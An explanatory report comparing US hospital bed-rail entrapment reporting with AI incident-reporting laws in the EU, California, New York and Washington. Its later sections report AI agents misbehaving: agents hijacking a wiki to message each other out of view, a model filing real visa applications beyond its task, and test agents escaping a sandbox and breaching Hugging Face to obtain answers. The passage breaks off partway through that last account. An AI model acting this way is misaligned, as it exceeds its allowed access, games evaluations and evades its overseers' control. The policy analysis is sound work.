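# Hospital bed rail deaths and the reporting of AI incidents

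## How bed rails trap patients, and what the comparison with AI asks

A bed rail, or side rail, is a rigid bar fixed to the side of a bed to keep a person in it or to help them move. Between 1 January 1985 and 1 January 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, received 901 reports of patients caught in hospital beds. The FDA's *Hospital Beds* page lists 531 deaths, 151 nonfatal injuries, and 220 cases in which staff stepped in before the patient was harmed. (These add up to 902 because of a small error in the agency's figures.) Most of the patients were frail, elderly or confused. The agency sent hospitals and nursing homes a safety alert in 1995, ten years after the first reports, and published recommended limits on the gaps in beds in 2006.

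The people who build and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. Some harms from AI systems will appear only once people use them, and then somebody has to hear of the harm, understand it and get the system changed. The United States had arrangements for doing all of this for beds. Whether similar arrangements could work for AI depends on how the ones for beds worked in practice, which in turn depends on what sort of hazard a bed rail is.

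### What rails are for and how they kill

According to *A Guide to Bed Safety*, a brochure that the FDA distributes, bed rails give patients something to hold when they turn over or get in and out of bed, make the bed's controls easier to reach, and make patients less likely to fall out while staff are moving the bed. Some patients also feel safer with rails. Staff have also used rails to stop confused patients from getting up, though rails are not meant to be restraints. Miles and Parker (1998) wrote in *Pictures of Fatal Bedrail Entrapment*, a letter to a medical journal, that nobody knew whether rails made falls less likely or made them worse, since patients also fall over and through them.

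Entrapment means getting caught in a gap in or around the rail, the mattress or the bed frame. A year earlier, in *Deaths caused by bedrails*, the same two University of Minnesota researchers (Parker and Miles, 1997) had worked out the main ways it kills. They searched death certificates, incident reports and accident investigations that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for consumer goods, had gathered from 1993 to 1996. They excluded deaths involving vest restraints, then reconstructed, re-enacted and drew the patterns they found in the rest.

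The study described 74 deaths. In 70 per cent of them, the person was wedged between the mattress and the rail, with the face pressed into the mattress. In 18 per cent, the neck was caught and compressed within the rail. The other 12 per cent had slid partly off the bed and hung from the rails with the neck bent or the chest squeezed. *Rates of Death Associated with Use of Bedrails* (Huffman, 1998), a summary of the study for family doctors, reports that 51 of the dead were over 70 and 69 per cent were women. It adds that in the neck deaths a latch failed and the rail dropped onto the person's head, and that the exact mechanism was unclear in four cases. The percentages cover only deaths in one agency's files, and unrecorded deaths could have a different mix.

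Doctors call the usual cause of death positional asphyxia, which means that the position of the body compresses the neck or chest until the person can no longer breathe. A strong, alert person would pull free, but someone with dementia or little muscle strength may be unable to, or may not understand what is happening.

The 1997 drawings rested on short written reports, so the two cases in the 1998 letter are unusually good evidence. A ceiling camera happened to record one of them, with a clock in the picture. A nurse had centred a semi-conscious man with a head injury on his bed. Ten minutes later, his left leg was moving off the mattress into the space between the upper and lower rails. Over the next two minutes, he slid down into that space because the head of the bed was raised, and once his pelvis was over the edge, his weight pulled him into the six-inch (15 cm) gap between the upper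 rail and the mattress frame. He hung there with his chest compressed, and when staff found him 14 minutes later, they could not revive him. The whole sequence took 26 minutes, so a nurse making half-hourly rounds could have missed all of it.

The other patient was a small, confused woman who slid between the mattress and the rail. Even with the mattress pushed hard against the opposite rail, the gap was only four inches (10 cm) wide. Staff had twice found her trapped by the rail shortly before. Her alarm was designed to sound when movement pulled a string out of a box, but the string did not come out on the night she died.

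### Why the hazard appeared only in use

The gap that killed her depended on where the mattress lay at the time, so an engineer looking at the rail alone would not have found it. The engineer would have had to examine the whole bed system, meaning the frame, rails, mattress, end boards and accessories, which often come from different makers. Parker and Miles concluded that rails, mattresses and beds were "often assembled and used as separate products", and called for a single redesign of how they fit together. Larry Kessler, who directed the FDA's engineering laboratories, similarly said in KUNC's radio report *Bedrails Can Cause Deaths in Frail, Elderly* (2006) that the problem sometimes came from people assembling beds out of different parts.

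Patients can be trapped even when nobody has been careless. *A Guide for Modifying Bed Systems and Using Accessories* (2006) notes that hospitals replace mattresses more often than frames. It was written by the Hospital Bed Safety Workgroup, which the FDA had set up in 1999 with bed makers, health-care organisations and patient advocates. If a replacement mattress is slightly narrower than the original, it leaves a gap that wasn't in the bed's design. Parts also change with age, and the FDA's answers to common questions list wobbling rails and softened mattresses as reasons to measure a bed again. A gap can even open and close within one night, because a patient's weight and movements compress and shift the mattress, as the FDA noted in its alert *Entrapment Hazards with Hospital Bed Side Rails* (1995).

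The risk also depends on the patient and the ward. The workgroup's list of risk factors includes a small body, confusion, weakness and uncontrolled movement, as well as rooms that staff cannot see into, few staff at night, and care that does not anticipate ordinary needs such as going to the toilet. A patient who needs the toilet and gets no help may try to climb out of bed. None of these factors is present when a manufacturer tests a new bed in a workshop.

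Broken parts were sometimes to blame, as the latch failures in the 1997 study show. Figures for portable rails, which people add to a bed that came without them, suggest that this was the exception. Pollitzer and Kim (2014), in *Request for Ban or Standard for Adult Portable Bed Rails*, gave the CPSC's commissioners a staff review of 180 incidents from 2003 to 2013, 174 of them deaths. Entrapment accounted for 163 incidents. Only two involved a structural failure, and neither of those injured anyone. Many of the reports lacked details, and most of the deaths took place in private homes, so the proportions may not carry over exactly to hospital beds. But the difference is large enough to support the conclusion that broken parts were rarely to blame.

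KUNC reported Kessler's view that "when the beds are put together correctly, there's almost never a problem." The FDA's current advice on portable rails is more cautious. *Safety Concerns about Adult Portable Bed Rails* warns that even a well-designed rail that suits the bed and is used properly can be a hazard to some people, particularly those with dementia or delirium.

Gentles, a Canadian conference speaker, describes an experiment in *Alternating Pressure Mattresses and Bed Entrapment* that supports the more guarded view. He had investigated several deaths on air mattresses whose cells inflate and deflate in turn, a common treatment for bed sores. He checked one of these beds with the standard test tool, a 15-pound (6.8 kg) cone and cylinder with the dimensions of a small adult's head and neck. With the mattress still, the bed passed every test. He then left the tool at the edge of the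 mattress, against the rail, and ran the mattress through its normal cycle. The tool slowly sank into a gap made by its own weight, while the moving cells pushed it forward until its "neck" lodged against the end of the rail. The dead patient had been in exactly that position. The bed passed at 11.50 and failed at 12.15, although every component worked as its maker intended.

New equipment keeps creating similar hazards. NHS England's review of recorded incidents, *Patient entrapment in beds, bed rails and related devices*, found fatal asphyxiation where beds met mattresses, trolley frames and automatic turning devices.

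### The terms of a reporting system

Regulators call the period after a product goes on sale or into use "post-market". The Institute of Medicine's *Safe Medical Devices for Children* (2006) explains why some problems become evident only then. Many more patients use the device, including kinds of patient nobody had tried it on. They also use it for longer, in less well-equipped places, and sometimes with less experienced staff. Clinical studies can miss rare events both before and after a product goes on sale.

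The remaining option is to collect cases. An adverse event report is a notice that a product may have caused or contributed to a death, an injury or a malfunction. Someone has to suspect the product before filing one, and that can be difficult. Frances Flynn died in a Sacramento nursing home in May 2004, stuck between her bed rail and her mattress. According to KUNC, the home told her son that she had passed away during the night, and he learned that there had been an accident only when the coroner wanted an autopsy. The official cause of death was sudden cardiac arrest, so a search of death certificates by cause would not have linked her death to the bed.

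A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Examples include the 220 cases in which staff intervened and the two occasions when staff found the woman in the 1998 letter trapped but alive. Miles and Parker called such events "rehearsal incidents" and thought they should lead to immediate changes to the patient's bed.

Turning a count of reports into a rate requires a denominator, the number of people or uses exposed to the risk. The FDA's running total was about 691 reports and 413 deaths at the start of 2006, 803 and 480 at the start of 2009, and 901 and 531 at the start of 2013. Reports therefore came in at about 37 a year in the first interval and about 25 a year in the second. Beds may have become safer, hospitals may have used fewer rails, or staff may have reported a smaller share of incidents, and the totals alone are not enough to tell these explanations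 apart.

Choosing the right denominator is also difficult. The United States had about 2.5 million hospital and nursing home beds in use around 2010, so 37 reports a year is roughly one for every 67,000 beds. Most of those beds held people in little danger. The Hospital Bed Safety Workgroup described entrapment as rare among bed users in general but not among the elderly, frail or confused. A useful rate would be based on the number of such people behind rails on a given night.

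Once an agency has its evidence, it may publish guidance, which is a recommendation that is not legally binding. The FDA's *Hospital Bed System Dimensional and Assessment Guidance to Reduce Entrapment* (2006) set out the limits on gaps as guidance, although individual states could write them into their own rules. Another response is a recall, which is the repair, relabelling or removal of a product already sold, so a recalled bed may well stay on the ward with a new part.

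### What the comparison asks

In AI policy, the developer is the organisation that builds a model or system, and the deployer is the one that uses it. Suppose a developer sells a housing office a language model, a program that produces text, which summarised documents well in testing. The office sets it to keep every summary under a hundred words. A caseworker with sixty files to clear reads only the summaries. One summary leaves out a tenant's request for more time, and the tenant loses the flat. The model performed as it had in testing, the word limit was sensible, and the caseworker followed the office's routine. As with the bed, the harm came from the combination, and a test of the model alone could easily have missed it.

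The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls monitoring AI systems after deployment a crucial practice, because the systems vary in their behaviour and can act unpredictably. This monitoring ranges from incident tracking to field studies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compiles the gaps, barriers and open questions in this work, drawing on three workshops NIST held with practitioners in 2025 and its review of the literature. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an AI incident as an event that "did or could have caused harm" to people, property or the environment, so their definition includes near misses.

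The safety system for bed rails had four parts: a duty to report incidents, recognition of a pattern in the reports, a design limit, and repair or recall. Any one of these can fail without the others, so each needs its own comparison with AI.

A duty to report determines whose knowledge reaches the regulator. A nurse who finds a patient trapped can see both the injury and the rail. The tenant in the example may never learn that a model played a part in the decision, the caseworker may not notice the omission, and the developer may never hear of the case. A law will produce few reports if it puts the duty on someone who is unlikely to know about both the harm and the model's part in it.

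Recognising a pattern means seeing that separate events share a cause. Bed rail deaths were few but similar, with the patient's head, neck or chest trapped in one of a handful of gaps. AI harms may be much more numerous and much less alike, and the system involved in one report may have changed before the next report arrives.

A design limit turns a pattern of incidents into a requirement that manufacturers can build to and inspectors can check. For beds, the limit could be a length in millimetres, because human heads and necks have a known range of sizes. The equivalent quantity for an AI summary that omits an important sentence is far from obvious.

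Repair and recall deal with products already in use. Hospital beds last for years and often change hands. By 2006, Miles was warning that the older beds, which were the most likely to be unsafe, were ending up in home care and hospices as hospitals cut back on rails. A developer that runs its AI model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, which no bed maker could do. But if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its parameters, the developer may not know who has a copy.

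## Who had to report a death in a hospital bed

From 1984, US law required companies that made hospital beds to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, and about malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. This was the rule when the FDA's count of bed entrapments began in January 1985. Hospitals and nursing homes, whose staff were most likely to find a trapped patient, had no such duty and rarely reported anything. *Medical Device Reporting* (1997), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, gives this account. In 1986 the same office had found that fewer than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that the more serious a problem was, the less likely the agency was to hear of it.

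Congress responded in November 1990 with the Safe Medical Devices Act, which extended the duty to report to "user facilities", meaning hospitals, nursing homes and similar institutions. The reasoning was that only a facility's own staff have direct access to both the patient and the device. The Act also covered distributors. The rule requiring them to report became final automatically in May 1992, when the FDA missed a deadline set in the Act. The agency confirmed this in a September 1993 notice, according to its *Medical Devices; Medical Device Reporting* (2005). Today distributors only have to keep records of incidents.

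Facilities had a legal duty to report from late 1991, but the FDA did not publish its final regulation until December 1995, and the regulation came into force on 31 July 1996. Until then, the detailed instructions for facilities were not binding. So for almost seven of the 28 years covered by the FDA's bed count, only makers had to report, and for nearly five more the agency could enforce little beyond the text of the Act.

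### What the rule requires

*Medical Device Reporting* (2021), Part 803 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the detailed rules and sets different duties for three kinds of reporter.

| Who reports | Event | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| User facility | Death | FDA, and the maker if known | 10 work days |
| User facility | Serious injury | Maker, or the FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 work days |
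| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and the maker | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurs | Maker | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or a malfunction of that kind | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm | FDA | 5 work days |

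Facilities also send the FDA a yearly summary. The agency can write to a manufacturer and require it to meet the five-day deadline for every later event of the same nature, for as long as the letter specifies (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit*).

The deadline starts when the reporter "becomes aware" of information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. A manufacturer becomes aware when any of its employees does, but a facility becomes aware only when its medical personnel do. Medical personnel include licensed or certified carers, people with a professional or scientific qualification, staff who handle complaints, and their supervisors. If a cleaner finds a resident trapped, the facility's ten days start when the cleaner tells one of these people.

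A device "caused or contributed to" a death if it was, or may have been, a factor in it. The regulation expressly includes poor design, inadequate labelling and user error. If the reporting duty had covered only broken parts, most of the bed deaths would have fallen outside it.

The duty is much narrower where nobody is hurt. Facilities need not report malfunctions at all, and a malfunction means that the device failed to meet its specifications or perform as intended. If a nurse frees an unharmed resident from a bed that is working as its maker intended, it seems that neither the home nor the maker has to report it. The FDA nevertheless received reports of 220 near misses, some of which may have come from facilities that reported more than they had to. GAO found that the Act did not require at least 57 per cent of the reports that facilities sent between 1992 and 1995, and considered them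 a burden on the agency's reviewers, but extra reports of this kind would have been useful for beds.

A facility or maker may also choose not to report a death if it has information that would lead a doctor, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer to reasonably conclude that the device played no part. It must keep that information on file for FDA inspectors to read. A death certificate that lists a heart-related cause, as Frances Flynn's did, would make that conclusion easier to reach.

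Two provisions are meant to make reporting less frightening. A report is not necessarily an admission that the device, the company or its staff caused the event, and whoever files it may deny that the report is an admission. The FDA is also prohibited from disclosing which facility filed a report, except to the device's maker, to certain parts of government, or in an enforcement case.

These duties and deadlines have not changed recently. In mid-2026 the government's continuously updated online edition of the code still listed them under the headings *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* and *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* The FDA's summary of the facilities' duties, on the search page of its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, also matches the older text. The agency amended some of its device rules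 from 2 February 2026, but PolicyRisk's *FDA's Tedious Typo Cleanup in Device Quality Rules* (2025) describes corrections that add no requirements.

### One death, from the ward to the database

Suppose a nurse in a nursing home finds a resident dead between the mattress and the rail early on a Monday. In a 1995 alert, the FDA told staff in this position to inform their facility's contact person, who is responsible for reporting to the agency. The home is aware of the death as soon as the nurse is, so barring public holidays, the contact person has until the Monday two weeks later to send the FDA's Form 3500A to the agency and the maker. Makers and importers have to file electronically, but eCFR's *How do I submit initial and supplemental or followup reports?* still lets facilities mail a paper form.

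The contact person has to name a device and its maker, which is awkward when the frame came from one company and the mattress from another. The form has room for more than one device, but the gap between the frame and the mattress isn't part of either product, and each company can reasonably blame the other's. A company that receives information about a device it did not make must forward it to the FDA with a letter explaining that the device is not its own.

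The maker must report the death within 30 calendar days of learning of it. It must investigate, evaluate the cause, and get any information the home left out, either by contacting the home or by examining and testing the bed. If it cannot complete the report, it must explain why. Testing may reveal little about a bed death, since the gap may have closed by then. If the maker concludes that beds of this kind need a repair to prevent substantial harm, the five-day deadline applies.

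Both reports go into MAUDE, the database the FDA set up in 1992 for the reports the new Act would produce and opened to the public in 1999. MAUDE now receives more than two million device reports a year, including some on devices that use AI, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*. Each reporter's filing is a separate record, so anyone who simply counts records will count this death twice.

The public can read the bed's brand and model, the date, an account of what happened, the resident's age, and whether the maker could examine the bed, but not the name of the nursing home. The FDA does not vouch for the contents. Its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that a report does not show that the device caused the death, and that rates cannot be calculated from the reports alone because events are under-reported and there is no denominator.

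The FDA is replacing MAUDE. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single database for all the products it regulates, and planned to add device reports by the end of May. MAUDE's search page was still running in July. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the move changes some of the codes on the electronic forms but not the duty to report.

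### Deaths at home, and the second agency

If the resident had died at home in a rented hospital bed, with only family present, nobody there would have had to report anything. Relatives can write to MedWatch, the FDA's voluntary reporting scheme, if they know it exists and suspect the bed. The bed's maker must report deaths at home too, but only once somebody has told it about them. But the regulation counts home health care groups as user facilities, so a visiting nurse's employer should report a death that the nurse discovers.

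In FDA's 2009 consumer article *Practice Hospital Bed Safety*, the agency's nurse-consultant Joan Ferlo Todd said there had been very few reports from private homes. She thought this might reflect under-reporting, since "the reporting system for these incidents is set up for health care facilities". FDA's *Electronic Homecare Bed Correction*, a later notice about one maker's home beds, warns that patients at home are at greater risk because it takes longer for anyone to notice that they are trapped and respond. The small number of reports therefore probably doesn't mean that beds are safer at home.

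Some deaths fall outside the FDA's authority because another agency regulates the bed or rail, and a grieving family can hardly be expected to know which one. The FDA regulates a bed only if it is a medical device, meaning that it is intended to treat, prevent or diagnose disease. An adjustable bed from a furniture shop may have the same moving back section and a snap-on rail, but the CPSC regulates it as a consumer product. The CPSC also regulates portable rails sold as household goods, and now has its own binding rule for them.

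Recalls of Medline's bed products were split between CPSC and FDA. CPSC's *Medline Industries Recalls 1.5 Million Adult Portable Bed Rails* covers rails sold between 2009 and 2024, with two deaths reported. In October 2026 Medline began recalling all its own-brand beds, rails, mattresses and accessories because of fire and entrapment risks, and that recall appears in an FDA notice, *Medline Updates Customers and Patients on Repair and Replace Program* (2026). An analyst at either agency who checked only that agency's files would have seen only part of the problem.

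The split also affected the early count. When the FDA issued its alert in August 1995, it knew of 68 deaths since January 1990, or about 12 a year. Parker and Miles found 74 deaths in the CPSC's files for 1993 to 1996, or at least 18 a year. The two sets may overlap, and the CPSC also collected death certificates, which do not depend on anyone choosing to report. Still, the FDA, which was responsible for hospital beds, evidently learned of only some of the deaths.

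### Facilities that did not report

The 1990 Act was meant to close the largest gap, but for several years it mostly failed. The Congressional Budget Office had expected facilities to add about 40,000 reports a year. Between fiscal years 1992 and 1995, facilities sent about 3,200 a year, covering all types of devices.

GAO found that makers reported 5,976 deaths in those four years and facilities 978. Neglect doesn't explain all of the difference, because makers had to forward every report they received from a health professional, even if they knew their device was not to blame, whereas a facility could ask the patient's doctor and conclude that there was nothing to report. An FDA official called the difference only a gross estimate of possible under-reporting. In a 1993 bulletin, however, the agency had described "obviously gross underreporting or misunderstanding". Facilities had sent it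 2,834 reports, of which only 664 should have gone to the FDA, while makers had sent 47,605 reports of deaths and serious injuries, even though most reports to makers start in a health care facility.

Misunderstanding was common. The FDA mailed its draft rules to more than 150,000 facilities and individuals in 1992. The next year, health departments in Colorado, Texas and Massachusetts surveyed 468 facilities for the agency and found that only 46 per cent knew about the requirements. In Colorado, officials also visited 175 facilities chosen at random. GAO's *Safe Medical Devices*, a letter of February 1994, reports that 36 per cent of these had fully put the Act into practice and that 26 per cent of the staff fully understood it. The FDA read the written reporting procedures of 119 facilities and found that nine matched its draft rules.

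FDA officials and medical professionals told GAO that staff also failed to report problems because they feared legal liability, particularly when user error was involved. A bed death often looks like user error, because staff raised the rail and chose the mattress. Failures to report were also unlikely to be caught, because the FDA had few investigators for more than 70,000 regulated facilities.

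The reports that did arrive were often late or incomplete. Forty per cent of the 1,875 that the Act required took longer than the ten days allowed. Nearly half of all the reports from facilities in the four years omitted the patient's outcome.

These figures are thirty years old and come from before the detailed rules were binding, so today's facilities may do better. But the FDA still lists under-reporting among the weaknesses of its data, and it no longer relies on the general duty to report alone. In the 1990s it was considering whether a sample of facilities could supply enough data. Since 2002 it has run MedSun, which its August newsletter describes as a network of more than 300 clinical facilities that report through a secure online system (FDA, 2026). A few hundred trained and willing reporters may be more useful than tens of thousands who have never heard of the rule, but a rare event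 such as an entrapment can easily happen at a facility outside the network.

### Makers that did not report

A death in a facility should produce two reports, one from the facility and one from the maker, so the FDA should learn of it even if one of them doesn't report. But many facilities didn't report, which often left only the maker's report, and makers also failed to file.

Med-Mizer, a company in Batesville, Indiana, made electric and adjustable hospital beds. A patient died after trying to get out of one in its low position and getting their head caught between the mattress and the side rail. FDAnews' *Med-Mizer Warned for MDR Failure After Patient Wedges Head, Dies* states that the company filed no report and told FDA inspectors it had no reporting procedure for that kind of bed. In 2008 it had also replaced or repaired about 124 beds because of faulty welds without sending the agency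 a written report. The FDA sent the company a warning letter.

The death was an entrapment in the most common of the positions that Parker and Miles drew in 1997, so the company could hardly have doubted that its bed "may have" contributed. But it had not set up a way to handle reports of such deaths.

Inspectors caught the omission in this case, but inspection is slow and does not always work. GAO's *Medical Device Problem Reporting* (1990) describes a company that made a home monitor for interrupted breathing. Between 1983 and 1989, the company received at least 70 complaints linking the monitor to deaths, and it did not fully comply with the reporting rules. The FDA inspected the company eight times between 1984 and 1989, but took four years from the start of the 1984 rule to identify the under-reporting.

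More recent evidence covers devices in general, and the main complaints are that reports are late and vague. Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, summarises a study in *The BMJ* of reports sent to MAUDE from September 2019 to December 2022. More than a million were late or lacked valid dates. Three makers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8 per cent of the late reports, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). One maker, Becton Dickinson, replied that its reports came from a search through two million old service records after an inspection, and that it had not held back customers' complaints. If so, some of the late reports were for events the company had previously missed.

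The FDA has also let some makers report in less detail. Until 2019, companies with an exemption could send quarterly spreadsheets in place of individual reports, and those events never appeared in MAUDE. The agency then announced that it had ended the programme. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a second *BMJ* study, which found that the FDA still allowed summary reports under unpublished exemptions. Of these summaries, 57 per cent identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11 per cent were wrongly marked as covering a single event, which left almost 12,000 events out of the count.

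## Who has to report an AI incident

From 1984 until Congress changed the law in 1990, hospital bed makers had to report deaths, but the hospitals and nursing homes where people died did not. Most laws on AI incidents leave a similar gap by requiring reports from the company that develops a model but seldom from the hospital, bank or housing office that uses it.

In July 2025, as Wei and Heim noted, only China and the European Union (EU) required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. California passed a law that September, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar ones. The main duties in the EU, California and New York are as follows.

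| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious incident | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | National authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice allows 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
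| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, the police or another suitable authority |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state |

### Two duties in Europe

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. The Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops an AI system or model and places it on the market. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.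 *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that these are all harms that have already happened, so providers don't have to report near misses under Article 73.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the reporting deadline starts once the provider has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This threshold is close to the one in the US device rule, under which a nursing home has to report a bed that "may have" been a factor in a death. The provider can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

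Other parts of the definition are harder to apply. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), reports broad industry criticism that the Act leaves many terms vague or undefined. The European Commission tried to narrow them in draft guidance in September 2025. Under that draft, breaches of fundamental rights count only if they are large-scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The case of the tenant who lost a flat because of a bad summary would probably not qualify, even if the housing office's software counted as high-risk.

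Article 73 also applies to little so far, because amendments in 2026 postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. The postponed rules include Article 26, which requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider and then the authorities. This is the closest duty in these laws to the one Congress gave hospitals in 1990. A&O Shearman explains that the Commission meant its draft guidance to help deployers as well as providers.

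Article 55, by contrast, is in force. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", by default those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The deadlines of 5 and 15 days come from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 and made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

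Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete information. Outsiders still learn very little about what companies file. In September a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about a dormant German wiki. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) had taken over the wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the spokesperson would not say when the report had arrived, although the law's only test is whether the company delayed. Nobody had shown any measurable harm, so it was unclear which deadline applied, if any.

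OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident, which involved RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission confirmed this to the news site Euractiv and said it knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether the law required OpenAI to report this incident, or the one it did report.

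### The state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
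- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to make it do so, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

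Hospital beds killed people one at a time, so no bed death would have come near this threshold. If an AI model similarly caused a few deaths each year by repeatedly giving dangerous medical advice, SB 53 would require its developer to report them only if they involved loss of control, stolen parameters or the kind of deception the law describes.

A developer's report can be short. It has to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but does not have to. A bed maker, by contrast, must investigate each death and try to obtain any information the nursing home left out.

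Members of the public can also report incidents, through a confidential portal on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. A hospital whose patient was harmed could use the portal, but SB 53 does not require it to.

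The public will see almost nothing from these reports. The code, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, exempts them from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. A hospital in California will not be able to look up an AI model the way it can look up its beds in MAUDE, the FDA's database.

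Merken and Scarcella's Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) gives the maximum fine under SB 53 as $1 million per violation. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law protects whistleblowers, as the Office of the Governor of California (2025) stressed when Gavin Newsom signed it. But in August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

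New York's original bill used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition. The Illinois law uses the same one. New York's law differs mainly in its 72-hour deadline, which Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* presents as stricter than anything companies face in Europe. The shorter deadline will matter little if few incidents meet the definition. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of SB 53 by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

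### Demands and advice from Washington

No general federal law requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella list the rules that might cover some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if nobody loses data or money. Members of Congress have introduced a bill to cover attempts by a model to evade human oversight.

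The White House became involved in October 2026, after the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the administration's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, then told developers to immediately report such incidents and repair any damage. A few days later, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to notify federal officials.

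The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the rules or security measures its operator set up to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. Near misses are a separate category, and companies can share information about both with the three agencies. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker was directing the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, though the task force is also interested in hacks and "jailbreaks", in which users get round a model's safeguards.

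The practices go well beyond SB 53's short statement. Under them, companies should preserve evidence, keep tamper-proof logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting. The federal definition also covers many more events than the state laws do. But neither the practices nor the definition is binding, and the task force's demand for disclosure does not appear to rest on any statute. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, wrote at the end of November that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

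### The Hugging Face breach

A breach in the summer of 2026 tested several of these rules. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, describes how it happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Some of the AI agents in the test ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a powerful unreleased model. Researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

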